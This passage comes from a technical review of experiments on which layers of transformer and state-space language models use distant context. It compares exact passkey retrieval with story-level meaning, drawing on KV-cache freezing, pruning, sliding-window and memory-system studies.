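The map works on one token at a time, so it can't add information from the rest of the text. It still raised retrieval from 44.0 to 93.7 percent in Qwen3-8B and from 11.6 to 60.7 percent in Llama. Most of what Qwen3-8B had failed to retrieve was therefore already in its frozen states, but in a form the upper layers couldn't use.

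In Llama, the remaining problem was mostly in the keys. Giving the upper layers the correct keys while keeping the predicted values raised retrieval to 99.1 percent, whereas correcting only the values raised it to 79.6 percent. The predicted values contained enough information to produce the right number, but the model couldn't locate it using the predicted keys.

The same correction didn't work in Qwen3-8B. Supplying the correct keys with predicted values tripled the added loss on ordinary text, and supplying the correct values with predicted keys lowered retrieval from 93.7 to 82.4 percent. Correcting both removed almost all the added loss. Keys and values that are each slightly wrong in a consistent way can evidently work better than a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, which is another combination that never occurs in normal use.

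In Llama, freezing the states of distant text hurt ordinary prediction mostly because of a mismatch in format. Without the linear map, freezing from halfway up added 0.56 nats to the loss on tokens that the model could not copy from earlier text, and freezing from layer 20 still added 0.41, although retrieval had largely recovered by then. With the map, these increases fell to 0.09 and 0.03 nats. The results without the map could easily be misread as showing that ordinary prediction depends on late processing of the distant text and exact retrieval does not, which is the reverse of the conjecture.

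One of their early tests suggests that exact strings are especially fragile. With an early version of the map, another model returned 17 wrong numbers, 13 of which differed from the correct one only in the last digit, such as 4729999 for 4729995. In a follow-up, the model found 26 of 36 needles with the map alone and all 36 when the researchers gave the upper layers the correct keys and values for digit tokens. These results may reflect the map's imprecision more than any special role for late layers, since a small error can change a digit without changing the gist of a sentence.

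### Changing the topic of a continuation

In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) had four Qwen 3 models keep writing after their memory of the text had changed, which none of the experiments above did. While a model was explaining how to make espresso, they overwrote part of its cache with entries from an explanation of the life of a star.

The topic changed in 64 of 324 runs, and in all 64 the researchers had overwritten every layer. Overwriting only the first or last quarter of the layers never changed the topic. The result for the last quarter is consistent with the conjecture's claim that meaning is held lower down, but the first quarter had no more effect, and the researchers didn't test the middle half separately. The topic might be in the middle layers, or it might be spread so widely that overwriting any one quarter of the network can't change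 it. The researchers also used only one pair of topics, and some runs collapsed into repetition.

### Stories and passkeys in Mamba

*Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* indirectly connects stories and passkeys in a single model, Mamba-130M. The model has 24 layers, numbered from zero, each with its own recurrent memory. A quantity called the timestep controls how strongly each new word replaces what is already in that memory. The study compared these timesteps with how long people took to read each word of ten stories. The timesteps of layers 16 and 17 predicted reading times best, explaining 14 and 18 percent of the variation on their own, while no other layer explained more than 8 percent. They also responded less to sentence boundaries than those of neighbouring layers, which suggests that layers 16 and 17 keep information for longer.

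The researchers then emptied one layer's memory at a time and asked the model to repeat a six-digit passkey from the start of the input. With layer 17's memory emptied, accuracy was zero even on 600-token inputs. With layer 16's emptied, it was 10 to 20 percent at 800 tokens. These two layers, which best matched human story reading, were therefore also among those the model needed most to recall an exact string, the opposite of different layers handling different tasks.

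However, accuracy also fell to zero without layer 0 and dropped noticeably without layer 7 or 13, so the researchers' caveat about general damage applies. They could have checked for this by measuring how much emptying each layer harmed prediction on short passages. The link to stories is also weak, because a layer that predicts how long people spend on a word isn't necessarily one that Mamba uses to continue a plot. Layers 16 and 17 were not particularly good at predicting reading times for a second set of texts, made up of articles.

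## Limiting which layers can see distant text

Scrambling or freezing earlier text changes the states that a model reads. Researchers can instead keep those states unchanged and block a chosen layer from attending to them, which usually keeps the model closer to normal conditions. Most of these experiments come from engineers who want to save memory by finding layers that can work without access to most of a document.

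### Pruning and sliding windows

Pruning deletes part of a layer's KV cache. A common rule scores each token j by the total attention it receives from later tokens, then keeps only the tokens with the highest scores:

s_j = Σ_{i>j} a_ij

A sliding window restricts a layer by distance instead. With a window of width W, token i can attend only to tokens i − W + 1 through i.

Suppose a passkey appears 15,000 tokens before the question, and a researcher limits layer 18 to a window of 2,048 tokens. Layer 18 can no longer attend to the digits, but layers 17 and 19 still can. If the researcher instead prunes tokens from layer 18, the digits remain only if they received enough attention. Pruning often happens before the model reaches the question, when nothing yet marks the digits as important, so it may unfairly lower passkey scores. It also deletes nearby tokens, so it tests access to distant text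 less precisely.

The starting point also affects what the experiment tests. Restricting one layer of an intact model tests whether the other layers can make up for that layer's lost access to distant text, whereas restricting every layer and then restoring one tests how much that layer can contribute by itself.

### Pruning one layer at a time

In *DepthKV*, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026) pruned one layer at a time in Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models summarized scientific papers, biomedical papers, government reports and court judgments, mostly 5,000 to 10,000 tokens long, and were scored on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap.

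Pruning some layers sharply reduced performance, while pruning others made almost no difference or helped slightly. The most sensitive layer varied between datasets and between models.

They used a permutation test to check whether the differences between layers were due to chance. They calculated the average score with each layer pruned, then the variance of those averages. If every layer mattered equally, swapping the layer labels would make no difference, so they shuffled the labels 10,000 times and recalculated the variance each time. For all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the real variance was larger than in any shuffle, giving a p-value of about 0.0001.

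This is strong evidence that layers differ, but one unusual layer would be enough to produce that result. The test also doesn't compare datasets, so the claim that the peaks move is based on comparing the graphs.

If the claim is right, the most sensitive layer can move even when the type of task stays the same, since all four datasets involve summarization. Finding different peaks for one story and one passkey prompt would therefore be weak evidence of a difference between the tasks. To test the conjecture, a researcher would first need to know how much the peak varies among stories and among passkey prompts.

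Pruning the sensitive layers also made the summaries shorter. Across layers, the correlation between summary length and ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.99, depending on the model and dataset. In one example, pruning a critical layer reduced Llama's summary of a court judgment to a single sentence. Some layers may therefore look important for using the document mainly because pruning them makes the model stop writing too soon.

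Dehghanighobadi and Fischer also tested whether sparing the middle layers helps. They always removed 60 percent of the cache overall but varied how the cuts were distributed across layers. Some versions used a stability score, based on how recognizable a layer's output remains after a tenth of the input words are deleted. The table gives ROUGE-1 for summaries and the percentage of exactly correct answers for HotpotQA.

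| How they pruned the cache | Gemma, scientific papers | Gemma, government reports | Gemma, HotpotQA | Llama, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 39.1 | 37.6 | 55 | 72 |
| Evenly across layers | 26.8 | 26.8 | 12 | 47 |
| Two middle layers spared, the rest pruned evenly | 28.5 | 23.2 | 23 | 66 |
| Two middle layers spared, the rest pruned by stability | 29.5 | 24.1 | 10 | 45 |
| By stability alone | 29.8 | 28.4 | 18 | 67 |

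When the other layers were pruned evenly, sparing two middle layers helped both models find short, exact answers but made Gemma's summaries of government reports worse. The conjecture predicts something closer to the opposite. However, sparing the same two layers didn't help on HotpotQA when the other layers were pruned by stability score, so sparing the middle layers can't explain the improvement by itself.

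### How many tokens each layer keeps

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DynamicKV*, compared different types of task in one Llama model. At each layer, they measured the average attention from the most recent tokens to all the others. They then pooled the results from every layer and kept the highest-scoring entries, allowing an average of 128 per layer. A 32-layer model would keep 4,096 entries in total, with more going to layers that have more high scores.

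The earlier layers kept more tokens on both synthetic tasks and code completion, and on code completion the last three layers did too. Summarization needed few entries in the upper layers. The pattern for document questions also differed from those for synthetic tasks and code.

The synthetic result fits poorly with a simple version of the conjecture, in which artificial lookup tasks depend mainly on late layers. Code completion fits somewhat better, because it often requires repeating an exact variable name. But the synthetic tasks in LongBench, the test suite the paper uses, ask the model to count distinct passages or identify the passage that a summary describes, rather than copy a random string.

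More importantly, these counts measure how many tokens a layer attends to, which can differ from how many it needs. Suppose a late layer puts 90 percent of its attention on one passkey digit, while an early layer spreads 90 percent evenly over 100 tokens. If there are 101 places to share, the early layer gets 100 and the late layer gets one, even if the late layer does all the copying. Exact retrieval may need very few tokens, so late layers could have low counts and still do the extraction.

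The differences between layers also had little effect on the answers. With an average of 512 entries per layer, Llama-3-8B scored 40.73 on LongBench when the allocation adapted to the task and 40.30 when an existing method gave every layer the same number. With the full cache, it scored 41.95.

### Choosing which layers keep full attention

A model takes less computation to run if only some of its layers keep full attention. Two methods from June 2026 choose those layers by measuring performance, which is closer to measuring which layers need full attention.

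*NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used prediction loss to choose which layers keep full attention in Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model. An automated research system designed and ran the study and wrote most of the paper, and the human authors checked that the results came from real runs.

They gave every layer a 2,048-token window while it processed the prompt, although the first ten tokens always remained visible. They then restored full attention to one layer at a time and measured how much this reduced the loss on the correct answer:

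Δ_ℓ = loss with layer ℓ restricted − loss with layer ℓ restored

The measurement was averaged over 64 prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the nine layers with the largest values kept full attention. Restoring full attention in layer 15 helped more than restoring it in any other single layer, but it reduced the loss by only 0.011 nats.

The test used 500 questions about chat histories averaging about 24,000 tokens. Accuracy was 73.0 percent with full attention in every layer, 64.6 percent with it in only the nine selected layers, and 54.2 percent with it in every fourth layer. Another method, which chose nine layers based on their attention patterns, reached only 38.2 percent. It chose no middle layers, so the middle layers may do something that early and late layers can't easily replace.

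However, the restriction applied only to the prompt. Once the model began generating an answer, every layer could attend to the whole text. The selected layers are therefore the ones where attending to distant text most helps the model process the prompt, including the question. Late layers could still have retrieved information while the model was answering.

The researchers also tried to rule out that the layers they had found were sensitive to any change. They repeated the ranking with 1,500-token prompts and got a very different order, with a rank correlation of 0.306. But a 2,048-token window covers an entire 1,500-token prompt, so both settings should give the same loss. The second ranking probably reflects little more than rounding errors, so this is a poor control.

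Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, selected layers using passkeys instead. Each prompt contained ten passkeys hidden in up to 16,000 tokens of text, and the model had to repeat them all. Each passkey was a sequence of 32 random words, such as "xray", "whiskey" and "lima".

They gave every layer an alternative that used linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. A gate α between 0 and 1 mixed the two outputs:

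H_mixed = α H_full + (1 − α) H_linear

Training adjusted all the gates together, penalizing large gates and any difference from the original model's hidden states at the answer tokens. The quarter of layers with the largest gates then kept full attention.

The two studies used different models, so only relative depth is comparable. Lan and colleagues also report the layers chosen by KL-LS, an earlier method that uses ordinary text. KL-LS restores full attention to one layer at a time and scores each layer by how closely the model's predictions match the original's. Their results allow a rough comparison between passkeys and ordinary text in the same model. GLA and GDN are types of linear attention. Layer numbers start from zero.

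| Model | Basis for selection | Layers kept | Early / middle / late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 36 layers | Loss on answers | 1, 3, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 21, 34 | 4 / 4 / 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with GLA, 28 layers | Passkeys | 1, 3, 11, 13, 14, 16, 21 | 2 / 4 / 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with GLA | Ordinary text | 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 24 | 0 / 1 / 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with GDN | Passkeys | 1, 6, 11, 13, 14, 16, 21 | 2 / 4 / 1 |
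| Qwen3-1.7B with GDN | Ordinary text | 6, 11, 16, 18, 19, 20, 21 | 1 / 2 / 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with GDN, 28 layers | Passkeys | 1, 11, 16, 18, 19, 21, 24 | 1 / 2 / 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with GDN | Ordinary text | 6, 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 | 1 / 1 / 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 48 layers | Passkeys | 0–6, 8, 26, 37, 38, 42 | 8 / 1 / 3 |

In Qwen3-1.7B, most of the layers selected using passkeys were middle layers, while most of those selected using ordinary text were late ones, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. In Qwen3-0.6B, both selections were mostly late layers. The passkey selections also varied a lot between models, and in the largest model they were mostly early layers.

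The comparison is imperfect because one method trains all the gates together and the other scores layers separately. Ordinary text is also a poor substitute for a long story, since most of it can be predicted from nearby words. Lan and colleagues also trained gates on ordinary text in Qwen3-0.6B, which would allow a fairer comparison, but their published rankings don't include the layers selected this way. With GDN, the resulting model scored 61.6 on RULER, compared with 64.7 when they trained the gates on passkeys.

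The passkey method may also favour early layers. Its training penalty covers the hidden states of every layer, so an error in layer 1 can count again in all the layers above it, while an error in the last layer counts only once. A large gate doesn't mean that only that layer can use distant text, because linear attention can still carry some of its information.

### Matching words at layer 0

In the *S³-Attention* ablation, Ma and colleagues varied which layers supplied features for their search index but didn't restrict any layer's access to the text.

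Keys at layer 0 carry no context, so matching features there is close to matching words. For Llama-3.1-8B, the experiment started with layer 0 and added layers 12, 16 and 29 in turn. On MultiFieldQA, a set of questions about varied documents, the score fell only slightly, from 45.74 with layer 0 alone to 45.41 with all four layers. This fits the paper's claim that shallow layers act like keyword search.

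On Qasper, which asks questions about scientific papers, the score rose from 21.41 to 22.75 as more layers were allowed to see distant text. On NarrativeQA it rose by about one point overall, but only after layer 29 was added. Adding layers 12 and 16, in the middle of the model, didn't help. This counts against using the NarrativeQA score as evidence that middle layers hold the meaning of a story.

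These differences are small, and the gain on Qasper didn't appear in Qwen2-7B, whose score fell from 20.35 to 20.21. Even for keyword search, Ma and colleagues added a conventional text search to their full system, partly because the features could miss rare items such as random identifiers.

### When another layer supplies the same information

Restricting one layer may do no damage because another layer can retrieve the same information. Suppose only layers A and B can retrieve a passkey. The results depend on whether either layer is enough or the model needs both:

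| Experiment | Either layer is enough | Both layers are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict A only | No damage | Complete failure |
| Restrict B only | No damage | Complete failure |
| Restrict both | Complete failure | Complete failure |
| Restrict both, then restore A | Full recovery | No recovery |

Ranking layers by restricting or restoring them one at a time can miss the layers that matter most. Two important layers can both look useless, because restricting one has little effect if the other is enough, and restoring one has little effect if the model needs both. Lan and colleagues trained their gates together for this reason.

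Dehghanighobadi and Fischer suggest that some of the layers they could prune without harm were redundant, which is plausible because the heads that copy from distant text are usually spread over several layers. Single-layer tests could therefore be very misleading, since Johnston and Smith's models retrieved no needles when distant text was hidden from all the upper layers at once.

The Qwen3-1.7B results with GDN give more direct evidence. The selections based on passkeys and on ordinary text shared four layers, but one also had layers 1, 13 and 14, while the other had 18, 19 and 20. After further training, the two models averaged 70.2 and 69.6 on three tests of extracting facts from text, so one early and two middle layers could do about as well as three late ones. However, the training used about two billion tokens, so the layers may have become interchangeable only during training.

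### When later tokens pass the information on

A layer with a sliding window may also get distant information indirectly. Suppose a token 1,000 positions before the question attended to the passkey in layer 12 and kept some information about it. Layer 18 can then read that information from the nearer token, even if its window excludes the passkey.

This can happen repeatedly. If every one of L layers has a window of width W, information can travel at most W − 1 tokens per layer, or L(W − 1) tokens in total. For a 32-layer model with a 512-token window, this is 16,352 tokens. Each step also moves the information up a layer, which may be one reason Bogdan's probes found distant information in deeper layers.

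DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested whether models do this. They gave five models a single-token secret code, followed by filler and a question about the code. Each model kept cache entries for only the most recent 512 tokens. The researchers deleted older entries but didn't recompute the remaining ones, which could therefore still contain information from the deleted text. For comparison, they ran each model on the last 512 tokens alone.

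The models had to give the code a higher score than three alternatives, so guessing would give 25 percent. While the final step could still read the code's own entry, all five models were always right. One token later, when it could not, the results diverged:

| Model | Accuracy just after the code's entry was gone |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% |
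| Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model from Meta | 100% |

The stronger models must have stored information about the code in later tokens and used it from there. With a longer introduction to the code and a few more tokens of filler, Mistral still scored 89 percent and Glimmer 96 percent, while Llama fell to 56 percent and the Qwen models were near chance.

Deleting the opening tokens can disrupt a model, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because all five models still scored 100 percent with those tokens gone. Mistral and Glimmer use sliding windows in their published designs, so they may have learned to pass information forward during training. But the models differ in many other ways, and DeLise and Cromelin don't claim to have identified the cause.

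In another test, the code remained in the cache but its introduction did not. With the longer introduction, the models identified the code 95.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 40.2 percent when they processed only the last 512 tokens. The cache entries for the code or the tokens after it must have contained the information that this was the secret code. A layer can therefore still use the binding that the introduction established after losing access to the introduction itself.

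In a harder version, the researchers put the code 32 to 256 tokens outside the window and, much earlier in the text, explained how to recognize it. When at least 512 tokens of filler separated the explanation from the code, Glimmer averaged 62.9 percent and Mistral 39.9 percent. The other three models were close to chance.

Passing on a whole passkey would be harder, because a random five-digit number contains about 17 bits of information, while choosing among four codes takes only two. The experiment also limited every layer at once and did not trace which layers passed the code on.

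Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference*, go further and argue that nearby tokens absorb so much distant information that later layers don't need to reread the whole text. They designed a window that gets narrower from halfway up the model. In layer ℓ of N, it hides this share of the earliest text, apart from a few opening tokens:

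hidden share = 1 − 0.7^((ℓ − N/2) / (N/2))

This window hides about 16 percent of the text from the layer three quarters of the way up the model and 30 percent from the top layer. Every layer could still attend to a passkey anywhere in the last 70 percent of a document, so good performance with this window wouldn't show that late layers don't need distant text.

For exact retrieval, the argument also conflicts with Johnston and Smith's result, because the lower layers of their models could still attend to the distant needles. If nearby tokens had picked up the needles' contents in those layers, the models should have retrieved at least some of them. The gist of a story might be easier to pass through nearby tokens than a random number, since it doesn't require every detail to be preserved. In that case, restricting late layers could hurt passkey retrieval more than story continuation, even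 if those layers normally attend to distant text for both tasks.

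## Systems that store context at a chosen depth

Adding a memory to a language model means choosing which layers will hold it. Several recent systems store distant text in one part of the network, and their scores show what a model can still do with the text when it is stored there. The evidence is indirect because the designers chose the depth for speed or by trial and error, and usually changed the form of the memory too.

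### Writing a book into the last quarter of the layers

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model with no long-range attention. Every layer has a sliding window of 8,000 tokens, so anything older can survive only in the model's weights, which keep changing as the model reads. The system, TTT-E2E, works like this:

1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens, predicting each from the ones before it.
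2. It computes how its weights would have to change to predict those tokens better, and takes one step in that direction.
3. It reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights.

The second step is ordinary gradient descent, continued on the document itself:

W_i = W_{i−1} − η · (1/b) Σ ∇ℓ_t(W_{i−1})

Here b is the number of tokens per step, ℓ_t is the prediction loss on token t, and η sets the step size. Only the last quarter of the layers change, and only one feed-forward network in each. Each of those layers also has a second feed-forward network that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training.

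This helps an ordinary model little, because its weights weren't trained to be a good starting point for such steps. Tandon and colleagues therefore ran the same reading process on every training text and adjusted the starting weights to lower the loss during reading.

They also varied how many layers changed in a 24-layer model with 760 million parameters. When only the last one or three layers changed, the model fell behind full attention as the text grew longer. It kept pace when the last six changed, and changing the last 12 worked about as well.

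Each extra layer that Tandon and colleagues update adds storage as well as depth, so their result doesn't establish that a story's context belongs in the top quarter of a model. They treat the result as a matter of storage. Updating six middle layers instead of the last six would separate the effects of storage and depth, but in their long-context tests they updated only final layers. Final layers also take the least compute to update, because the correction starts at the output and passes down through every layer above the ones it changes.

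One variant updated every layer and had a loss of 2.806, compared with 2.805 for the standard version. That test used texts of 8,000 tokens, which fit inside the attention window, so it did not measure how well either version uses distant text.

### Books and passkeys in the same model

The main comparison used models with three billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. On books, TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every position in the text. On RULER's passkey test, it did no better than a model with a sliding window and no other memory:

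| Tokens of text | Full attention | Full attention in every sixth layer | Sliding window only | TTT-E2E | TTT-KVB, with a compressed memory in every layer | *Share of the text inside the window* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | *1.00* |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 | *0.50* |
| 32,000 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | *0.25* |
| 64,000 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.10 | *0.13* |
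| 128,000 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 | *0.06* |

TTT-E2E's accuracy halves each time the text doubles, as expected if it finds the passkey only when the passkey is still inside the window (see the last column). The updated weights do not measurably improve its accuracy.

On books, most of TTT-E2E's lead over full attention comes from early tokens, and the lead already exists in the first 1,000 tokens, before the weights have changed, so it isn't evidence of memory. Better evidence comes from the plain sliding-window model, which falls further behind full attention as the text grows. TTT-E2E keeps its lead, so the updated weights must be supplying something that the window can't.

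It isn't clear that the updates store the plot. In a separate test, they lowered the loss by 0.018 even when full attention could already reach the entire text, so they do more than make up for text that is out of reach. They might also adapt the model to an author's vocabulary and habits, which could improve its predictions a good deal without it remembering plot details.

Tandon and colleagues also had their models continue passages from books for another 8,000 tokens, and scored the continuations with Qwen3-8B. TTT-E2E's text had a lower loss than the full-attention model's. But the passages were only 8,000 tokens long, and a low loss under another model mostly shows that the text is predictable.

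Even so, a model can fail to retrieve nearly every distant passkey and still use distant text to predict a book better, and late layers can hold whatever produces that gain. Taken at face value, this is the reverse of the conjecture, since a memory in the late layers helped with stories but not with exact strings.

Compression is a more likely explanation than depth. The digits of a passkey contribute a few terms to an average over 1,000 tokens in a single step, whereas an author's habits push the weights in the same direction repeatedly. The table also suggests that the form of the memory matters more than its location. TTT-KVB, which keeps a compressed memory in every layer, and two models with recurrent layers failed just as badly. The model that kept uncompressed text in every sixth layer found 69 percent of passkeys at 64,000 tokens. None of these models kept uncompressed text only in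 the late layers, which is the case the conjecture is about.

### Exact strings in a memory made of weights

A memory made of weights can keep exact strings. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, Zhao and Jones (2026) gave small 12-layer models a memory that also learns while the model reads, but each token changes only a few of its entries. They placed it in layers 2, 6 and 10, or in layers 2 and 10 only.

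Each of these memories has 262,144 slots, and a token reads the eight whose keys best match its query. After a stretch of text, the system rewrites the slots that the tokens read, to reduce this loss:

L = Σ_t ½ g_t ‖v_{t+1} − v̂_t‖²

Here v̂_t is what the memory returned for token t, v_{t+1} is the value of the next token, and g_t is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much the layer relies on its memory at that token. If the passkey is 964876, the slots that the "9" selects come to hold the "6". When the model later produces a "9" in a similar context, it retrieves the "6".

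The needle test hid five six-digit numbers in each text. Models without full attention often found fewer than 10 percent of them after one reading, more than 50 percent after a second, and more than 70 percent after further readings. Retrieval worked on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, although training had used texts of only 4,000. The same memory also improved prediction on long documents, and prediction got significantly worse when the researchers stopped the memory from updating. So one memory can serve both retrieval and prediction if it keeps individual tokens separate enough.

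Zhao and Jones also found that while one of their models repeated a passkey, layers 2 and 10 both read memory slots that contained the right digits. On a Wikipedia article, the memory gate in layer 2 stayed high for almost every token, while the gate in layer 10 rose mainly at rare names such as "Llion Jones".

A late layer that specializes in rare names gives the conjecture only weak support, because layer 2 was also available to store those names and the researchers didn't switch off each layer separately to see which one the model needed. The observation also comes from single examples in very small models. When Zhao and Jones added the memory to models with full attention, the models learned not to use it, so the pattern may be weak evidence about ordinary transformers.

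### Storing one state per token

CoMem, by Liu and colleagues, avoids this kind of compression. It stores one complete hidden state for every token, taken at a depth j that the engineer chooses:

1. **Write.** Cut the document into chunks of 512 tokens, run each chunk by itself through the first j layers, and store the resulting states.
2. **Select.** When a question arrives, use a keyword search to choose up to 12 chunks.
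3. **Read.** Run the question by itself through the first j layers, place its states after those of the chunks, and run everything through the remaining layers. There, each token can attend to all the tokens before it.

With j = 0, the system stores plain text and runs the whole model on the same chunks, so this setting is a fair baseline. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers.

The upper layers were not originally trained on states prepared in this way, so Liu and colleagues trained small adapters for them on ordinary books. At j = 12 and 16,000 tokens, the model found 7 of 100 needles without the adapter and all 100 with it. As in the freezing experiments, the stored states had contained the number, but in a form the upper layers couldn't use.

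They trained a separate adapter for each depth and obtained these scores:

| Depth j | Relative depth | RULER | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rerun everything) | 0% | 99.19 | 41.59 |
| 6 | 17% | 98.29 | 40.38 |
| 9 | 25% | 97.55 | 39.02 |
| 12 | 33% | 96.07 | 38.27 |
| 18 | 50% | 55.41 | 28.65 |

The RULER tasks here were needle tests and a test of tracking variable assignments. LoCoMo consists of questions about events in long conversations, and another model grades most of the answers.

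The scores fall slowly until j = 12 and then collapse. A control experiment shows why it would be wrong to conclude from this that the hidden states still contain exact strings a third of the way up the model but have lost them by halfway.

### Why the control points to the way chunks were written

For the control, Liu and colleagues ran the selected chunks and the question through the first 12 layers as one continuous text, then continued from the states at that depth as before. The score returned to 99.19.

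The control had to match the model run without a pause, because each layer works only on the states it receives from the layer below, so pausing after 12 layers and then resuming doesn't change the computation. The control and CoMem differ only in the first 12 layers, where CoMem processed each chunk and the question separately, so that separation must have caused CoMem's 3.12-point loss at j = 12. Storing states at that depth can't have caused it, nor can any inability of the upper 24 layers to use properly written states.

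The same reasoning applies at j = 18. The collapse there shows how much the model loses when its lower half can't pass information between chunks or from the chunks to the question, but it doesn't show that states halfway up the model lack the answer.

Moving from j = 12 to j = 18 cut those connections in layers 13 to 18 and left every late layer fully connected. If late layers could extract exact strings without help, the RULER score should have fallen much less than it did. The collapse fits better with the activation-patching results, in which retrieval often began around the middle of the model. The test isn't clean, however, because the adapter for j = 18 had a quarter fewer parameters than the one for j = 12, and each depth had one main training run.

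When Johnston and Smith froze distant text at layer 22, the same model still retrieved almost every needle. This is compatible with CoMem's failure at a lower depth because the model in their experiment had processed the document as a whole, and the question could attend to it in every layer. Their late freeze left most of the network undisturbed, whereas CoMem isolates most of the network when it stores text at a late layer.

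Liu and colleagues then tested what the chunks were missing, using prompts that contained several labelled numbers. With chunks written separately, the model scored 92.5. Letting each chunk attend to the document before it in the lower layers raised the score to 100.0. Restoring the tokens' original position numbers without the earlier context lowered the score from 92.5 to 88.0, so position did not explain why separately written chunks scored lower.

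Adding only the 32 tokens before each chunk raised the score to 98.5, so most of the missing context was very close by. Chunk boundaries that fall between a label and its number may explain some of the loss, but they can't explain all of it. An adapter trained for the lower layers also reached 98.5 without seeing any extra text, so part of the loss was again due to format.

### Uneven losses across tasks

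At j = 12, the damage varied widely between tests. The last column below gives the scores of StreamingLLM, a method that keeps only the opening and most recent tokens. These scores roughly indicate how much each test depends on distant text.

| Test | What the model must supply | Rerun everything | Stored at j = 12 | Recent text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | Hidden strings and variable names | 99.19 | 96.07 | 23.37 |
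| LongEval | The number on a labelled line | 97.2 | 69.0 | 30.8 |
| LoCoMo | Facts from a long conversation | 41.59 | 38.27 | 25.63 |
| LongBench, six sets of questions | Short answers about documents | 12.31 | 12.15 | 11.11 |

StreamingLLM had no adapter, and its RULER score comes from a slightly different mix of needle tasks. Still, dividing CoMem's loss by the gap between the first and last scores puts the tests on a common scale. The loss was about 4 percent of the gap on RULER, 42 percent on LongEval, 21 percent on LoCoMo and 13 percent on LongBench.

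The smallest and largest losses are both on tests of exact retrieval. RULER hides a few strings in unrelated text, while LongEval consists of many lines of the same form, each with its own label and number. Even when the keyword search had found the right chunk, CoMem answered only 64 to 76 percent of LongEval questions correctly. The difficulty seems to be more in telling similar items apart than in copying digits. An experiment that used only one of these tests to measure exact retrieval could be very misleading.

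The tiny loss on LongBench shouldn't count as evidence that meaning survives storage at this depth. A model with only recent text scored almost as well, so losing the older text entirely would barely have lowered the score. On NarrativeQA, the one set of questions about stories, the baseline scored 3.88 and CoMem 4.12, both close to zero.

LoCoMo is more informative because using recent text alone works much worse on it. At j = 18, CoMem lost about 81 percent of the gap on LoCoMo and 58 percent on RULER. Isolating the lower half of the model hurt questions about conversations at least as much as it hurt exact retrieval, although the scale is too rough for the difference between the two figures to mean much.

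Storage depth affected two kinds of question in opposite ways on BABILong, which hides simple statements about people and objects in the text of books. Without adapters, moving from j = 6 to j = 12 lowered accuracy from 44.6 to 33.4 percent on questions that need a single fact, such as where someone is, but raised it from 53.9 to 60.3 percent on questions about who gave what to whom. The conjecture does not predict this small interaction between layer and task, since both kinds of question require the model to connect people with objects or places and neither involves continuing a story.

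### Inserting an answer near the output

*Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) adds a memory for personal facts to Qwen3-4B, another 36-layer model, without changing its weights. Small additional networks pick out facts such as "Mark is a doctor" from what a user writes. When the user asks a question, these networks look up the answer and insert it into the model.

At first, Wind added a vector for the answer directly to the hidden state. Accuracy was highest at layer 30, at 91 percent, and lower at earlier and later layers. At layer 35, it was 62 percent, and the model tended to repeat the inserted word over and over.

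He then inserted the answer as an extra key and value for the attention heads in layer 35 to read, and accuracy rose to about 100 percent. The value was:

v = α · (w / ‖w‖) · ‖h‖

Here w is the row of the model's output matrix that scores the answer word, ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, and α is a scaling factor. The value therefore already points in the direction that makes the model produce the word.

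The same layer gave poor results with one method and excellent results with another, which suggests that the best depth for inserting information depends on its form. But Wind also changed the timing. The second method inserted the answer only while the model produced its first token, which prevented the repetition. He reports results for this method only at layer 35, so an earlier layer might have worked just as well. The tests were also small. In one, the output-matrix values produced seven of eight answers on held-out facts.

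In this success at layer 35, the extra networks had already done the retrieval outside the model and translated the result into the format of the output. The result therefore shows that late layers can turn such a vector into an exact word, but not whether they normally fetch the word from distant text.

### Choosing one layer to search the document

*ILRe* uses a single layer to search a long document. To choose that layer, the researchers ran their passkey test and recorded how much attention each token received from the question. At each layer, they kept the 1,024 tokens that received the most attention and checked whether these included the entire passkey. They chose the lowest layer among those with the best results.

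This was layer 3 of 32 in a long-context version of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 5 in Qwen2.5-7B. Early layers generally found the passkey more reliably than later ones, so attention from the question can pick out an exact string long before the late layers.

The system uses the chosen layer only to select tokens, then runs them through the entire model again with the question to produce the answer. The long-context Llama scored 84.0 on RULER when given 4,000 tokens selected from a 128,000-token text, compared with 70.2 when it read the whole text. This result concerns locating a string, and the late layers may still be the ones that copy it.

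Small changes in the method had large effects. In Qwen2.5-7B, searching at layer 6 instead of layer 5 lowered the RULER score from 87.9 to 69.6 at 32,000 tokens. This sudden drop more likely reflects the particular attention heads in each layer than a gradual shift from form to meaning. How the system grouped neighbouring tokens could matter even more. At 128,000 tokens, one grouping method found none of the long identifiers in a needle test, while the standard method found all of them at the same layer.

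The researchers also compared four search layers in the standard Llama-3.1-8B, with 2,000 selected tokens:

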